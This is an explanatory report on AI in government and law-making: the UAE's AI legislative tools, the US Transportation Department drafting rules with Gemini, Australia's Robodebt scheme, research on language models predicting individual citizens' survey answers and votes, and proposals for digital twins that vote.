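The Emirati government wants AI to help write laws as well as apply them. In April 2025 the Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to the Financial Times article *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025), the office would build a database that connects federal and local laws with court judgments, government procedures and public services. AI would track how laws affect the population and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected law-making to become up to 70 percent faster.

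Many governments use AI to summarise bills. The Emirati system would also propose what to change, so it would help set the agenda. Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told the newspaper that the Emirates seemed to want to make AI a sort of co-legislator.

The Cabinet's AI adviser, approved in September 2026, consists of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. They also track whether ministries carry out the Cabinet's decisions. Unlike Albania's Diella, the adviser has no ministerial title, but it may have more influence because it works on the questions that ministers discuss. The ministers still take the decisions, but nobody outside the Cabinet can check how often they reject its advice.

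The United States, which holds competitive elections, has also planned to use AI in government. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported, in *Government by AI?*, that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly told staff that the rules did not need to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough". The department aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini producing the first text in about 20 minutes. According to ProPublica, it had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

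American regulations have the force of law, though unelected officials write them under powers Congress has delegated. Before most rules take effect, the agency must publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. It must also explain its choice well enough for the rule to survive a court challenge. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned this same department's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the department had not given adequate reasons.

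This makes one detail in ProPublica's report more worrying than the speed. A staff member recalled a presenter saying that the introductions to the department's rules were mostly "word salad", and that Gemini could produce that. An agency gives its reasons in those introductions. If the model writes them after somebody has settled on the result, a judge will read reasons that nobody acted on. Human lawyers also write justifications after the fact. Still, an American company harmed by a bad rule can sue, newspapers can publish leaks from angry staff, and voters can replace the president whose appointees run the department. An Emirati company might get a bad rule reversed by complaining to a ministry, but Emirati voters cannot replace their president.

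### What elections do in the federation

The Emirates are a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which chooses the president from its members. By custom, the ruler of Abu Dhabi becomes president and the ruler of Dubai becomes prime minister.

The only national elections are for the Federal National Council, which has 40 members. The rulers appoint 20 of them, and voters have elected the other 20 since 2006. At first the rulers selected fewer than 7,000 citizens as voters. The list has since grown to almost 399,000, and about 44 percent of those on it voted in 2023. Candidates stand as individuals because the state allows no political parties. Foreigners, who make up nearly nine tenths of the population, cannot vote.

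The Council debates bills and can propose amendments, but the president and the other rulers can enact a law over its objections. The elections therefore give the rulers some information and some citizens a voice, but voters cannot use them to remove the government.

Emirati voters never made these decisions, so the agent programme does not take them away. But it may weaken the informal resistance that any ruler meets from the people who work for him. Officials can delay an order they consider foolish, warn their superiors or make a quiet exception. Agents might do less of this, and citizens whose work the state no longer needs have less to bargain with. For now this is speculation, since the government says it will retrain its employees and has not announced that it will replace them.

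### Can good results replace elections?

Defenders of the Emirati model can point to the government's report that 92 percent of customers were satisfied with its priority services, a figure most elected governments would like to match. If agents improve those services further, a citizen might reasonably ask what an election would add.

The general argument has three steps. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them. Some person or machine is better than the voters at finding the good ones. Therefore that person or machine should decide. The philosopher David Estlund objected to the last step in the case of rule by experts. He argued that knowing more than other people does not give anyone authority over them, just as a doctor who knows what you should eat has no right to control what you eat.

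Henrik Skaug Sætra's *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020) is the most direct defence of a technocracy with AI in charge of policy. Sætra assumes that AI will become better than people at making policy, which involves large amounts of data and consequences that are hard to foresee. He considers objections about legitimacy, transparency, accountability, machines' lack of morality and people's need to take part in politics. He concludes that none of them defeats the idea, provided there are mechanisms for control and backup and people decide society's direction and fundamental goals. He suggests that such a system might even improve participation, because citizens could concentrate on those goals.

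Much depends on who "people" are here. If they are the citizens, they need a way, most obviously an election, to choose between goals when they disagree and to take back control if the system pursues the wrong ones. Sætra's argument would then change what elections are about, but not justify abolishing them. If "people" means seven rulers, his condition is met in a sense, but little remains of the improved participation.

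Goals and means also can't be separated as cleanly as the argument requires. Nearly everybody can agree that housing support should go to families in need. The disagreement starts when somebody has to weigh a disabled child against a low income, as the agent did at the fourth step of the example above. Citizens could vote on these weights too, but a government has thousands of them, and people often don't discover that a weight matters until it has hurt somebody.

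John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) extends Estlund's worry to rule by algorithm. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that algorithms make both harder even when the results are good. He considers resisting algorithms, by keeping them out of certain decisions or insisting on human review, and accommodating them, for instance by using technology to help human minds keep up. He doubts that either will succeed without sacrificing other things we value.

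Danaher's worry is about decisions that no human could explain under questioning, and it becomes more serious as the gap in ability between the systems and their supervisors widens. One reply is that citizens already understand little of what government does. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates or how a tax office selects returns for audit, and most of us live with that. This seems right about individual citizens, but some people do understand these decisions. A parliamentary committee can question the governor of the central bank, and economists can dispute the answers.

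Another reply is that results can matter more than participation. If a system prevented thousands of deaths a year that elected governments would have allowed, refusing it would look self-indulgent. This is a strong argument for using the system but a weaker one against elections, because voters who saw the deaths prevented would have good reason to keep it.

*Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari, 2022) sets a more specific test. On the theory it adopts, officials and judges exercise power legitimately only if their decisions serve the aims of a democratic lawmaker and rest on reasons that fit those aims and that the public can access. Machine learning has trouble meeting this test because it decides by statistical association. An applicant's score of 43 is not such a reason, and neither is the fact that applicants from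 the same district tended to repay late, if the law on housing support never mentioned districts. The problem is smaller where the system only assists, or where institutions still require someone to give proper reasons.

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard in demands of this kind. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* they point out that human decisions are opaque too, since people often do not know why they judged as they did. AI may even have an advantage, because an auditor can retest it on the same application with one detail changed, while a clerk would remember the first version. If the couple's refusal letter gives their income as the reason, the auditor can run the application again with a lower income to see whether the answer changes, and can do the same for a thousand other refusals.

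The reply works as long as someone outside the government is allowed to run the test and publish a failure. It also does not address the first part of Beckman and colleagues' condition. A perfect explanation of an Emirati decision would show that the agent had faithfully served the rulers' aims. People are better off with such good administration than without it, but it would not give the rulers a right to choose the aims.

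The argument from results has another weakness, which does not depend on any theory of legitimacy. It supports a government only while the results are good, and in the Emirates the government itself sets the targets, runs the agents, surveys the customers and reports the scores. If the scores were wrong or the results got worse, citizens would have no regular way to replace the people responsible. Elections do not guarantee that anyone corrects a harmful system quickly either, as Australians found when their government automated the recovery of benefit debts.

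## Robodebt: an automated benefits system that broke the law

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system followed fixed rules and contained no modern AI; a spreadsheet could have done the central calculation. This report includes it because a state removed human checks from decisions about hundreds of thousands of people, and because judges and a public inquiry have since documented it in detail. No such record exists for Albania's Diella or the agents planned in the Emirates.

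In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) put the government's unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion at least, against about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. Some of these people had been overpaid, but the government had no lawful basis for the amounts it demanded, and it left recipients to work out whether they owed anything.

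### How averaging created debts

The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so recipients reported their income every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office had a second income figure from employers, which often covered a whole year. Robodebt divided this figure evenly among the fortnights, a method officials called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

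A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and live on benefits for the next 13 with no earnings. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and treats the person as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 for which they correctly reported zero, so it calculates a debt they do not owe.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced it by A$400, so the system claims A$5,200 for 13 fortnights. The scheme's 10 percent penalty raises the claim to A$5,720.

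If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread the pay over the first 13 fortnights and found nothing wrong. But employers only had to give the financial year, according to the inquiry's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed every week.

### Who had to prove the debt

Officials had compared tax records with benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year they picked the roughly 20,000 files that looked most suspicious, read each one and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, they required the employer to provide details. They sometimes used average income, but often only after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income.

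Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. Each letter told the recipient that the two income figures differed and asked them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system averaged the income and issued a debt, so the state no longer had to show that they owed money.

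People had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact, so the department could have expected most people to end up with an averaged debt.

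A truthful reply could still lead to a debt. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the correct total for the year, with no warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online version, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so anyone who wanted to challenge a debt first had to guess how the department had arrived at it.

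Deanna Amato, a local government employee, never got the letters because they went to an old address. She learned of her alleged debt of A$2,754 when the government took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87 (Carney 2019). The alleged debt concerned a student benefit she had received in 2012.

### Why winning a case changed nothing

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, pointed out that the law required benefits to be calculated from actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Weeks later, the officials who drafted the Cabinet proposal left out any mention of averaging, wrote that no legislation was necessary and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal.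 The budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions, and many who did won. Terry Carney, a law professor who then sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five detailed rulings against the scheme on 8 March 2017. Murphy counted about 29 decisions against averaging by the end of that May. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, later told parliament that the inquiry had found 424 such cases and that the government had appealed none of them.

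When someone won at the tribunal, the department corrected that person's debt and went on averaging everybody else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. An appeal would have led to a published ruling on the principle, and the department might have lost. The New Daily (2023) reported that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable. People had a formal right to challenge their debts, and a few hundred did so successfully, but each win also removed from the dispute someone who had shown they could beat the department.

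From December 2016, newspapers and social media carried many reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and of people who first heard about theirs from a debt collector. Progress in Political Economy describes a website that collected more than 1,200 personal accounts. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded in the media by using information about individual recipients to discredit complaints, which the inquiry called an abuse of power.

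The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, might have stopped the scheme in early 2017, but officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and then gave him a false explanation of it. His April 2017 report left open whether averaging was legal and concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers cited the report in response to critics for the next two years.

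The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since examined six people whom the inquiry had referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). According to the independent MP Chaney's summary of the findings in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one former official had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and the other had misled colleagues in the policy department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal.

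The faults were public knowledge by early 2017. The Australian Government's response to the inquiry noted that most of the people targeted became targets after that, when the department began a further 681,292 reviews.

### What finally stopped it

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. Their lawyers, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), describe how they ran the litigation in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*. The government could not treat the Federal Court like the tribunal, because a judgment would be public and would apply to the method itself.

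In March 2019 the government's solicitors advised that averaging could not prove Masterton's debt, so the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end her case before a court could rule. It also recalculated Amato's debt, to less than two dollars, but her case continued. The solicitors had suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person had earned a steady wage.

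On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. Six days later it conceded that averaging Amato's income, adding a penalty and seizing her tax refund had been unlawful. It also agreed to pay her A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid. The court then declared her debt invalid with both sides' consent.

| Check | Date | Months after the start | Result |
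|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in the policy department | Late 2014 | Before it began | Officials left the warning out of the Cabinet proposal |
| Press and welfare groups | December 2016 | 17 | Ministers defended the scheme |
| First detailed ruling by Carney | March 2017 | 20 | The department kept using the method |
| Ombudsman's report | April 2017 | 21 | Ministers used it as a defence |
| Outside law firm's draft advice | August 2018 | 37 | Officials never had it finalised |
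| Solicitor-General's advice | September 2019 | 50 | The government prepared to concede |
| Federal Court declaration | November 2019 | 52 | Averaging alone could no longer create a debt |
| Royal commission's report | July 2023 | 96 | The public learned who had known what |

Several of the early checks reached the right answer but lacked the power to make the department apply it to everyone. The press was probably still necessary, since public anger made the scheme a target for lawyers and academics, but only a case that the government could not settle privately ended the scheme.

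### Refunds and settlements

In May 2020, the government promised refunds and cancelled the unpaid debts, after the Solicitor-General had advised that it would lose a class action over the money it had already collected. It settled the rest of the class action that November. The settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, added A$112 million to the refunds, including legal costs. He called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that anyone had known it was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

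The inquiry then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, which means roughly that officials harmed people by acting in a way they knew was unlawful, or without caring whether it was.

The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He thought the case for misfeasance was stronger for the years from 2017 on, though no court has tried that claim. Most claimants can choose either a fixed payment (A$1,750 or A$1,000) or an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who became mentally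 ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

About 125,000 people registered, and Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* estimates that payments for individual assessments will start in mid-2028. Some people will have waited more than ten years for full compensation.

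### What elections did

Australians voted twice while Robodebt was running, and neither election stopped it. At the July 2016 election, the online system had not yet fully started, so few voters could have known about it. By the May 2019 election, it had been in the news for more than two years, but voters returned the government under Scott Morrison, who had taken the plan to Cabinet as social services minister.

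People with unlawful debts made up fewer than 3 percent of enrolled voters, and other voters had other issues to consider. Elections may have encouraged the scheme. The royal commission found that there was very little welfare fraud, but that politicians from both major parties had found hostility to welfare recipients useful in campaigns. A government can win votes by treating a small group harshly, which is one reason that group needs access to courts as well as the right to vote.

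The 2022 election had more effect, although the scheme had ended by then. In *Accountability and justice*, the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs had already called for a royal commission, but senators from the governing parties dissented. The Labor opposition promised one, won the election and set it up within three months. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese presents the commission as fulfilling that promise.

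The new government had a strong political incentive to expose its predecessor. It produced more than 958,000 documents for the inquiry, and some of these made the second settlement possible. This form of accountability is slow and partisan, but it is hard to see who would expose a government's failures in a state where no rival can take office.

### Would a more capable AI have avoided this?

One reply is that Robodebt failed because it was crude, and that a modern AI system would never mistake a person's average income for the income on their payslip. The argument has some practical relevance because the department's successor has explored machine learning for detecting fraud and debts, though this is a "long, long way" from ready for use, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*.

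The reply is right about the arithmetic. A good language model would flag that someone who claimed unemployment benefits for half the year probably did not earn a steady wage all year. Officials used to ask employers for payslips in 20,000 cases a year, and an AI agent could do so in every case.

No model can work out a person's fortnightly income from the annual total alone. A$26,000 could come from a steady job, 13 well-paid fortnights or one large commission, and a capable system would flag the pattern as unknown. Somebody then has to decide what happens when the payslips are missing. If the government must prove the debt, it cannot demand repayment without that evidence. Robodebt's designers instead made recipients disprove the debt, and a better model with the same instructions would send out the same demand.

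A more capable system would not have made the scheme legal either. Pro Bono Australia published the argument that Robodebt differed from the usual government failures because the fault lay in the policy itself, not in how officials carried it out. The government's own competent lawyers told it in 2014 what was wrong, but officials left that advice out of the Cabinet proposal. They could have left out an AI legal adviser's opinion too.

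AI could give people better notice by looking for their current addresses, explaining calculations in plain language and answering the telephone at any hour. But the department chose not to print a telephone number, which it could have done without AI. If officials judged an AI system by the money it recovered, it could just as easily write letters that discourage people from appealing.

Appeals have a similar problem. Software could have read the tribunal's decisions and reported by May 2017 that about 29 of them rejected the same method. That report would have been valuable if it had gone to parliament or the press. Inside the department it might have changed little, because the law already required the policy department's head to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. A right to human review, which European law grants for some automated decisions, would not have been enough either,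 because the tribunal's members were human reviewers and could only help one person at a time. According to BTW Media, later versions of Robodebt involved more staff, yet averaging continued until 2019.

Greater accuracy could even make the remaining mistakes harder to correct. If a better system had wrongly billed only one in fifty of those 433,000 people, 8,660 people would still have faced false debts, and fewer officials would have believed them. A journalist could demonstrate the averaging mistake with one division, but these cases might have had no common error that a lawyer could put before a court.

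The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended remedies that apply however sophisticated the system is. It said departments should tell people when they use automated decisions, explain in plain language how these work, and give those affected a clear way to seek a review. Departments should also open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and a public body should have the power to audit the systems. The commission also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions and that senior officials learn of them.

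The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but by March 2026 it was still working on the legal framework and the audit body. In September a private member's bill proposed compulsory transparency, human oversight and rights of review (Wright, 2026, *No more Robodebt*). By then automated decisions were already spreading to aged care and disability support.

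## How accurately models can predict individual citizens

Robodebt replaced evidence about people's income with an estimate. A predicted vote replaces their political choices with an estimate too, so its accuracy matters a great deal. Current language models can predict most of a person's survey answers correctly, given enough information about that person. They are worse at telling similar people apart, and their errors do not always cancel out in the vote total.

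### The 480 voter types of 1960

The adman Edward Greenfield founded the Simulmatics Corporation in New York in 1959 to help the Democrats win back the White House. Its researchers, led by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, collected election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952. They sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters, according to History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*. One type, according to Digital Trends, was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". A campaign could use the computer to predict how each type would react if the candidate took a certain position.

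John F. Kennedy's campaign mainly wanted to know whether his Catholicism would hurt him. Simulmatics answered that it had already done most of the damage it would do. The company expected open bigotry to push Catholics, and others who resented prejudice, towards Kennedy, and so saw no reason for him to avoid the subject, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018). It also recommended a stronger stand on civil rights. Kennedy addressed his religion openly, took a stronger stand on civil rights and narrowly won, and Simulmatics claimed to have helped, according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*. The historian Jill Lepore, who wrote a book about the company, said in an interview carried by the radio station KETR (2020) that nobody can establish whether he would have done so anyway.

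The forecast is easier to check than the advice. Pool's team compared the simulated result in each state with the real one. *Simulation*, by Newell, Simon and colleagues, gives this comparison as an example of how to validate a political model. The team reported a correlation of about 0.8 for the northern states, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. That is a good result for old survey data, but it measures accuracy for states, not individual voters. The computer treated all lower-income Protestant women in the rural Midwest alike, and nobody tested whether it could predict how one of them would vote.

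Political scientists could predict individual votes without AI by the 1970s. In *The Simple Act of Voting*, Kelley and Mirer (1974) used surveys from four presidential elections in which interviewers had asked people beforehand what they liked and disliked about each party and candidate. They counted the likes and dislikes, predicted a vote for whichever candidate came out ahead, and used party loyalty to break ties. This method predicted 88 percent of the votes correctly. That is a useful benchmark for AI, although a choice between two well-known candidates is among the easiest political choices to predict. The 12 percent it got wrong was still many times larger than Kennedy's margin in 1960.

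### How a language model imitates a person

Researchers usually give an unmodified language model a description of the person before each question and instruct it to answer as that person would. The simplest description is demographic, such as a 52-year-old white woman in Ohio who is a moderate Democrat. The model then relies on what it learned in training about people like her.

A transcript of a long interview gives the model more information about a person. Sometimes it contains the answer to a question, and sometimes the model has to infer it. If a man mentions that he is a full-time student, the model can guess that he has no supervisor at work. Researchers can also give the model hundreds of the person's answers from earlier surveys, or fine-tune it on people's answers, which changes the model itself.

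All of these methods combine information about the person with assumptions about similar people. Two hours of conversation may reveal nothing about the person's view on a new tax, but a model given the transcript will still produce an answer.

### What "85 percent as accurate" means

The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly matched the population in age, race, region, education and political ideology. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and their views on current issues. The participants then took a series of surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers gave each participant's interview transcript to a language model and had it take the same surveys.

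The main survey was the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as religion, race relations and public policy. The model chose the same answer as the person on 68.85 percent of 177 questions. The people themselves repeated their own answers only 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the published result:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

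The model was 85 percent as accurate at predicting people's answers as those people were at repeating them, and it got about 31 answers in 100 wrong. With only demographic data, it was 71 percent as accurate as they were.

Dividing a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency is reasonable for research, since no model can be expected to match answers that the person would not repeat. It is more questionable for predicting votes. Suppose a woman repeats 60 percent of her answers when asked again, and the model matches 54 percent. The model scores 0.9, although it got nearly half of her answers wrong. Some of her changed answers may be careless, but others may be changes of mind, which an election is supposed to register.

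The measure also doesn't show how many questions were easy. If nine people in ten agree on something, a model can be right nine times in ten without knowing anything about anybody. Park and colleagues addressed this in November 2026, when they revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added surveys to the interviews:

| What the prediction is based on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
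| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic description (200 participants) | about 61% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

With only a demographic description, the model was barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. The model can therefore pick up real differences between individuals, but it needs a lot of data about each person. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and a government that wanted current predictions would have to keep collecting new answers.

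### The mega-study of digital twins

Models did much worse in another large test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They invited these people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. A digital twin of each person, usually GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers, took the same studies. The researchers then compared the twins' responses with the people's on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

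The study measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was one step off out of a possible six and scored 83 percent. The twins, which were given hundreds of personal answers, averaged 74.8 percent, barely more than the 74.6 percent for a model with only demographic data. A model with no information about the person scored 73.4 percent, and random answers scored 62.9 percent.

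The twins were more helpful for predicting who would score higher than whom. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic data alone. At 0.20, the twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation between people. The correlation was lower than average for political questions. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best configuration reached only 0.23.

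Park's results are more encouraging partly because the two teams calculate correlation differently. Park's team compared each person's answers with the model's across many questions, and a model can do well on that measure by knowing which opinions are popular in general. Peng's team compared people with one another on a single question. This is closer to predicting a vote, where everyone answers the same question and the model has to tell supporters from opponents.

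The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Park's team interviewed people about their lives and views, which covers many of the same topics as the General Social Survey. By the team's count, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave the model a basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng's team asked about situations that their participants had mostly never discussed. Predicting a vote between familiar parties is probably closer to Park's test, while predicting a vote in a referendum on an unfamiliar law seems closer to Peng's.

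Newer models with better data may close some of the gap. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. Park's team found the same problem in Claude Opus 5.5 when they gave it demographic descriptions. When they gave it interviews and surveys, its answers matched the actual person's 73 percent of the time and the uninformed model's 64 percent of the time. Nobody has yet shown that this improvement carries over to the unfamiliar questions in the mega-study.

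### Too little variety, and unequal mistakes

Digital twins resemble each other more than people do. In the mega-study, their answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park's revised study, the spread of the models' answers was 70 percent of the human spread when they were given demographic descriptions and 87 percent when they were given interviews and surveys. The models underrepresent people with unusual or extreme views. A ballot doesn't record how strongly voters feel, but a government that used such a model to predict who would be outraged by a policy could be badly wrong.

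Models also overstate how closely people's opinions follow their general ideology. Among Park's participants, the average correlation between a person's attitudes and ideology was 0.26, but it was 0.57 in simulations based on demographic descriptions and 0.38 in those based on richer data. Such models will tend to miss the religious conservative who wants higher welfare spending or the union member who opposes a minimum wage, and these voters can decide a close referendum.

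The twins in the mega-study tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If twins replaced votes, a poor person with radical views would be more likely than a rich moderate to have the wrong vote counted in their name, even though each would still formally have one vote.

Better data can reduce this inequality. In Park's revised study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points when predictions were based on demographic descriptions and 2.7 when they were based on interviews and surveys. The gap between ideological groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, about the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. But the gap between groups with different levels of religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

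For a vote, the direction of the errors matters even more, because errors that all point the same way add up across the population. The twins in the mega-study were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms that help choose whom to hire. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The researchers estimate that asking ten randomly chosen people would have predicted the average about as well.

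### How an accurate model gets the result wrong

Suppose that 520 of 1,000 citizens support a measure and 480 oppose it. A model that correctly identifies 80 percent of the supporters and 90 percent of the opponents would predict 464 supporters and 536 opponents, so the measure would fail even though a majority supports it.

| | Model predicts yes | Model predicts no |
|---|---|---|
| 520 supporters | 416 | 104 |
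| 480 opponents | 48 | 432 |
| **Total** | **464** | **536** |

The model predicts 848 people's votes correctly, or 84.8 percent, which is better than any result in Park's table. But it misclassifies 104 supporters as opponents and only 48 opponents as supporters. It therefore counts 464 votes in favour, and a measure that 520 of the 1,000 citizens support fails. At these error rates, the measure would pass only if at least 572 citizens supported it.

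A less accurate model could get the result right. If it correctly identified only 70 percent of each side, it would count 364 real supporters and 144 misread opponents as supporters, 508 in all, and the measure would pass. It would misread more people than the first model, but its errors in the two directions would nearly cancel out. Pollsters can reduce random error by asking more people, but the first model's error is systematic, so ten million citizens with the same error rates would still produce 46.4 percent.

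Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the total. If S is the real number of supporters, the model predicts 0.8 × S + 0.1 × (1,000 − S) votes in favour, so a prediction of 464 corresponds to 520 real supporters. But the rates may differ for every measure, and finding them would require polling a random sample of citizens. The model could still make that poll more precise, which is a good argument for using models in research. However, the total would then depend on a correction that few voters could check.

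### Filling in votes on consultation platforms

Some democratic platforms already guess votes that citizens didn't cast. On Polis, Remesh and Make.org, citizens write short proposals and vote on each other's. Nobody can read thousands of proposals, so most possible votes are missing, and software often fills them in before it groups the participants or identifies points of agreement. Polis, which Taiwan used to work out rules for Uber, fills the gaps with each proposal's average vote.

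A model may have to predict nearly all the votes in a consultation. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) includes a consultation on the future of Europe in which 54,421 people cast about 892,000 votes on 4,366 proposals. If everyone had voted on every proposal, there would have been almost 238 million votes, so a complete table of opinions would contain fewer than four real votes in every thousand.

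The September 2026 study used 14 consultations to test how well software can fill such tables. The researchers trained the systems on 70 percent of the votes people had cast, used 15 percent to choose settings, and kept the remaining 15 percent hidden to check the predictions. Some systems looked for participants with similar voting records, and others compared the wording of proposals. On three of the smaller consultations, the researchers also gave a language model a participant's known votes and asked it to predict the next one.

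They then asked how the predictions affected the overall results. In their illustrative example, a system predicts 75 percent of the hidden votes correctly but lowers a popular proposal's approval from 80 percent to 40 percent. Anyone reading the completed table would think that citizens had rejected a proposal most of them supported.

This problem appeared in the tests, where accuracy on individual votes was a poor guide to whether a system preserved the pattern of support. The system that predicted individual votes most accurately ranked fifth at keeping approval rates plausible. A proposal's approval rate in the completed table counted as plausible if it fell within the margin of error of the votes people had actually cast on it. No system achieved this for more than 95 percent of the proposals in any consultation.

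For three consultations with data on participants' backgrounds, Lequeu and colleagues also looked at groups such as women, young people or supporters of one political camp. For each proposal, they took the group whose approval rate the system got most wrong. This error averaged 21.7 percentage points even for the best system, though part of it may be noise, since two of the three consultations had only about six votes per proposal. The systems also did poorly at preserving the blocs of like-minded voters that such platforms are supposed to reveal. On a scale where 100 means the blocs stayed the same and 0 means they matched no better than chance, the best system averaged 22.9.

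The test of plausible approval rates assumes that the people who voted on a proposal were typical of those who did not. If a platform mostly showed a proposal to its likely supporters, a good system should lower the proposal's approval rate, but it would score worse on this test for doing so. This objection does not apply in the same way to the loss of voting blocs, because the researchers looked for blocs among the same participants before and after the software filled in their votes.

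When the systems had more votes from each participant, they predicted individual votes better and distorted group opinions less, but the share of proposals with plausible approval rates hardly changed. A platform can avoid some of the harm by publishing the real votes next to the completed table, so that readers can see how much of an apparent consensus comes from filled-in votes. Lequeu and colleagues accept filled-in votes only as an addition to consultations in which a broad and representative public already takes part. Other researchers go further and propose that digital twins cast votes.

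## The proposal to let digital twins vote

In 2018 César Hidalgo, who now works at the Center for Collective Learning in Toulouse, gave a TED talk called "A bold idea to replace politicians". He proposed that every citizen train and control a software agent that votes on laws, a system he calls augmented democracy. These digital twins would cast predicted votes on many separate questions, replacing the choice between a few parties every four or five years.

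No government has adopted the idea. Each citizen would have their own twin, whereas Albania's Diella is a single AI that acts for everyone. The twins' positions would differ as much as their owners' do.

### What is wrong with ordinary ballots

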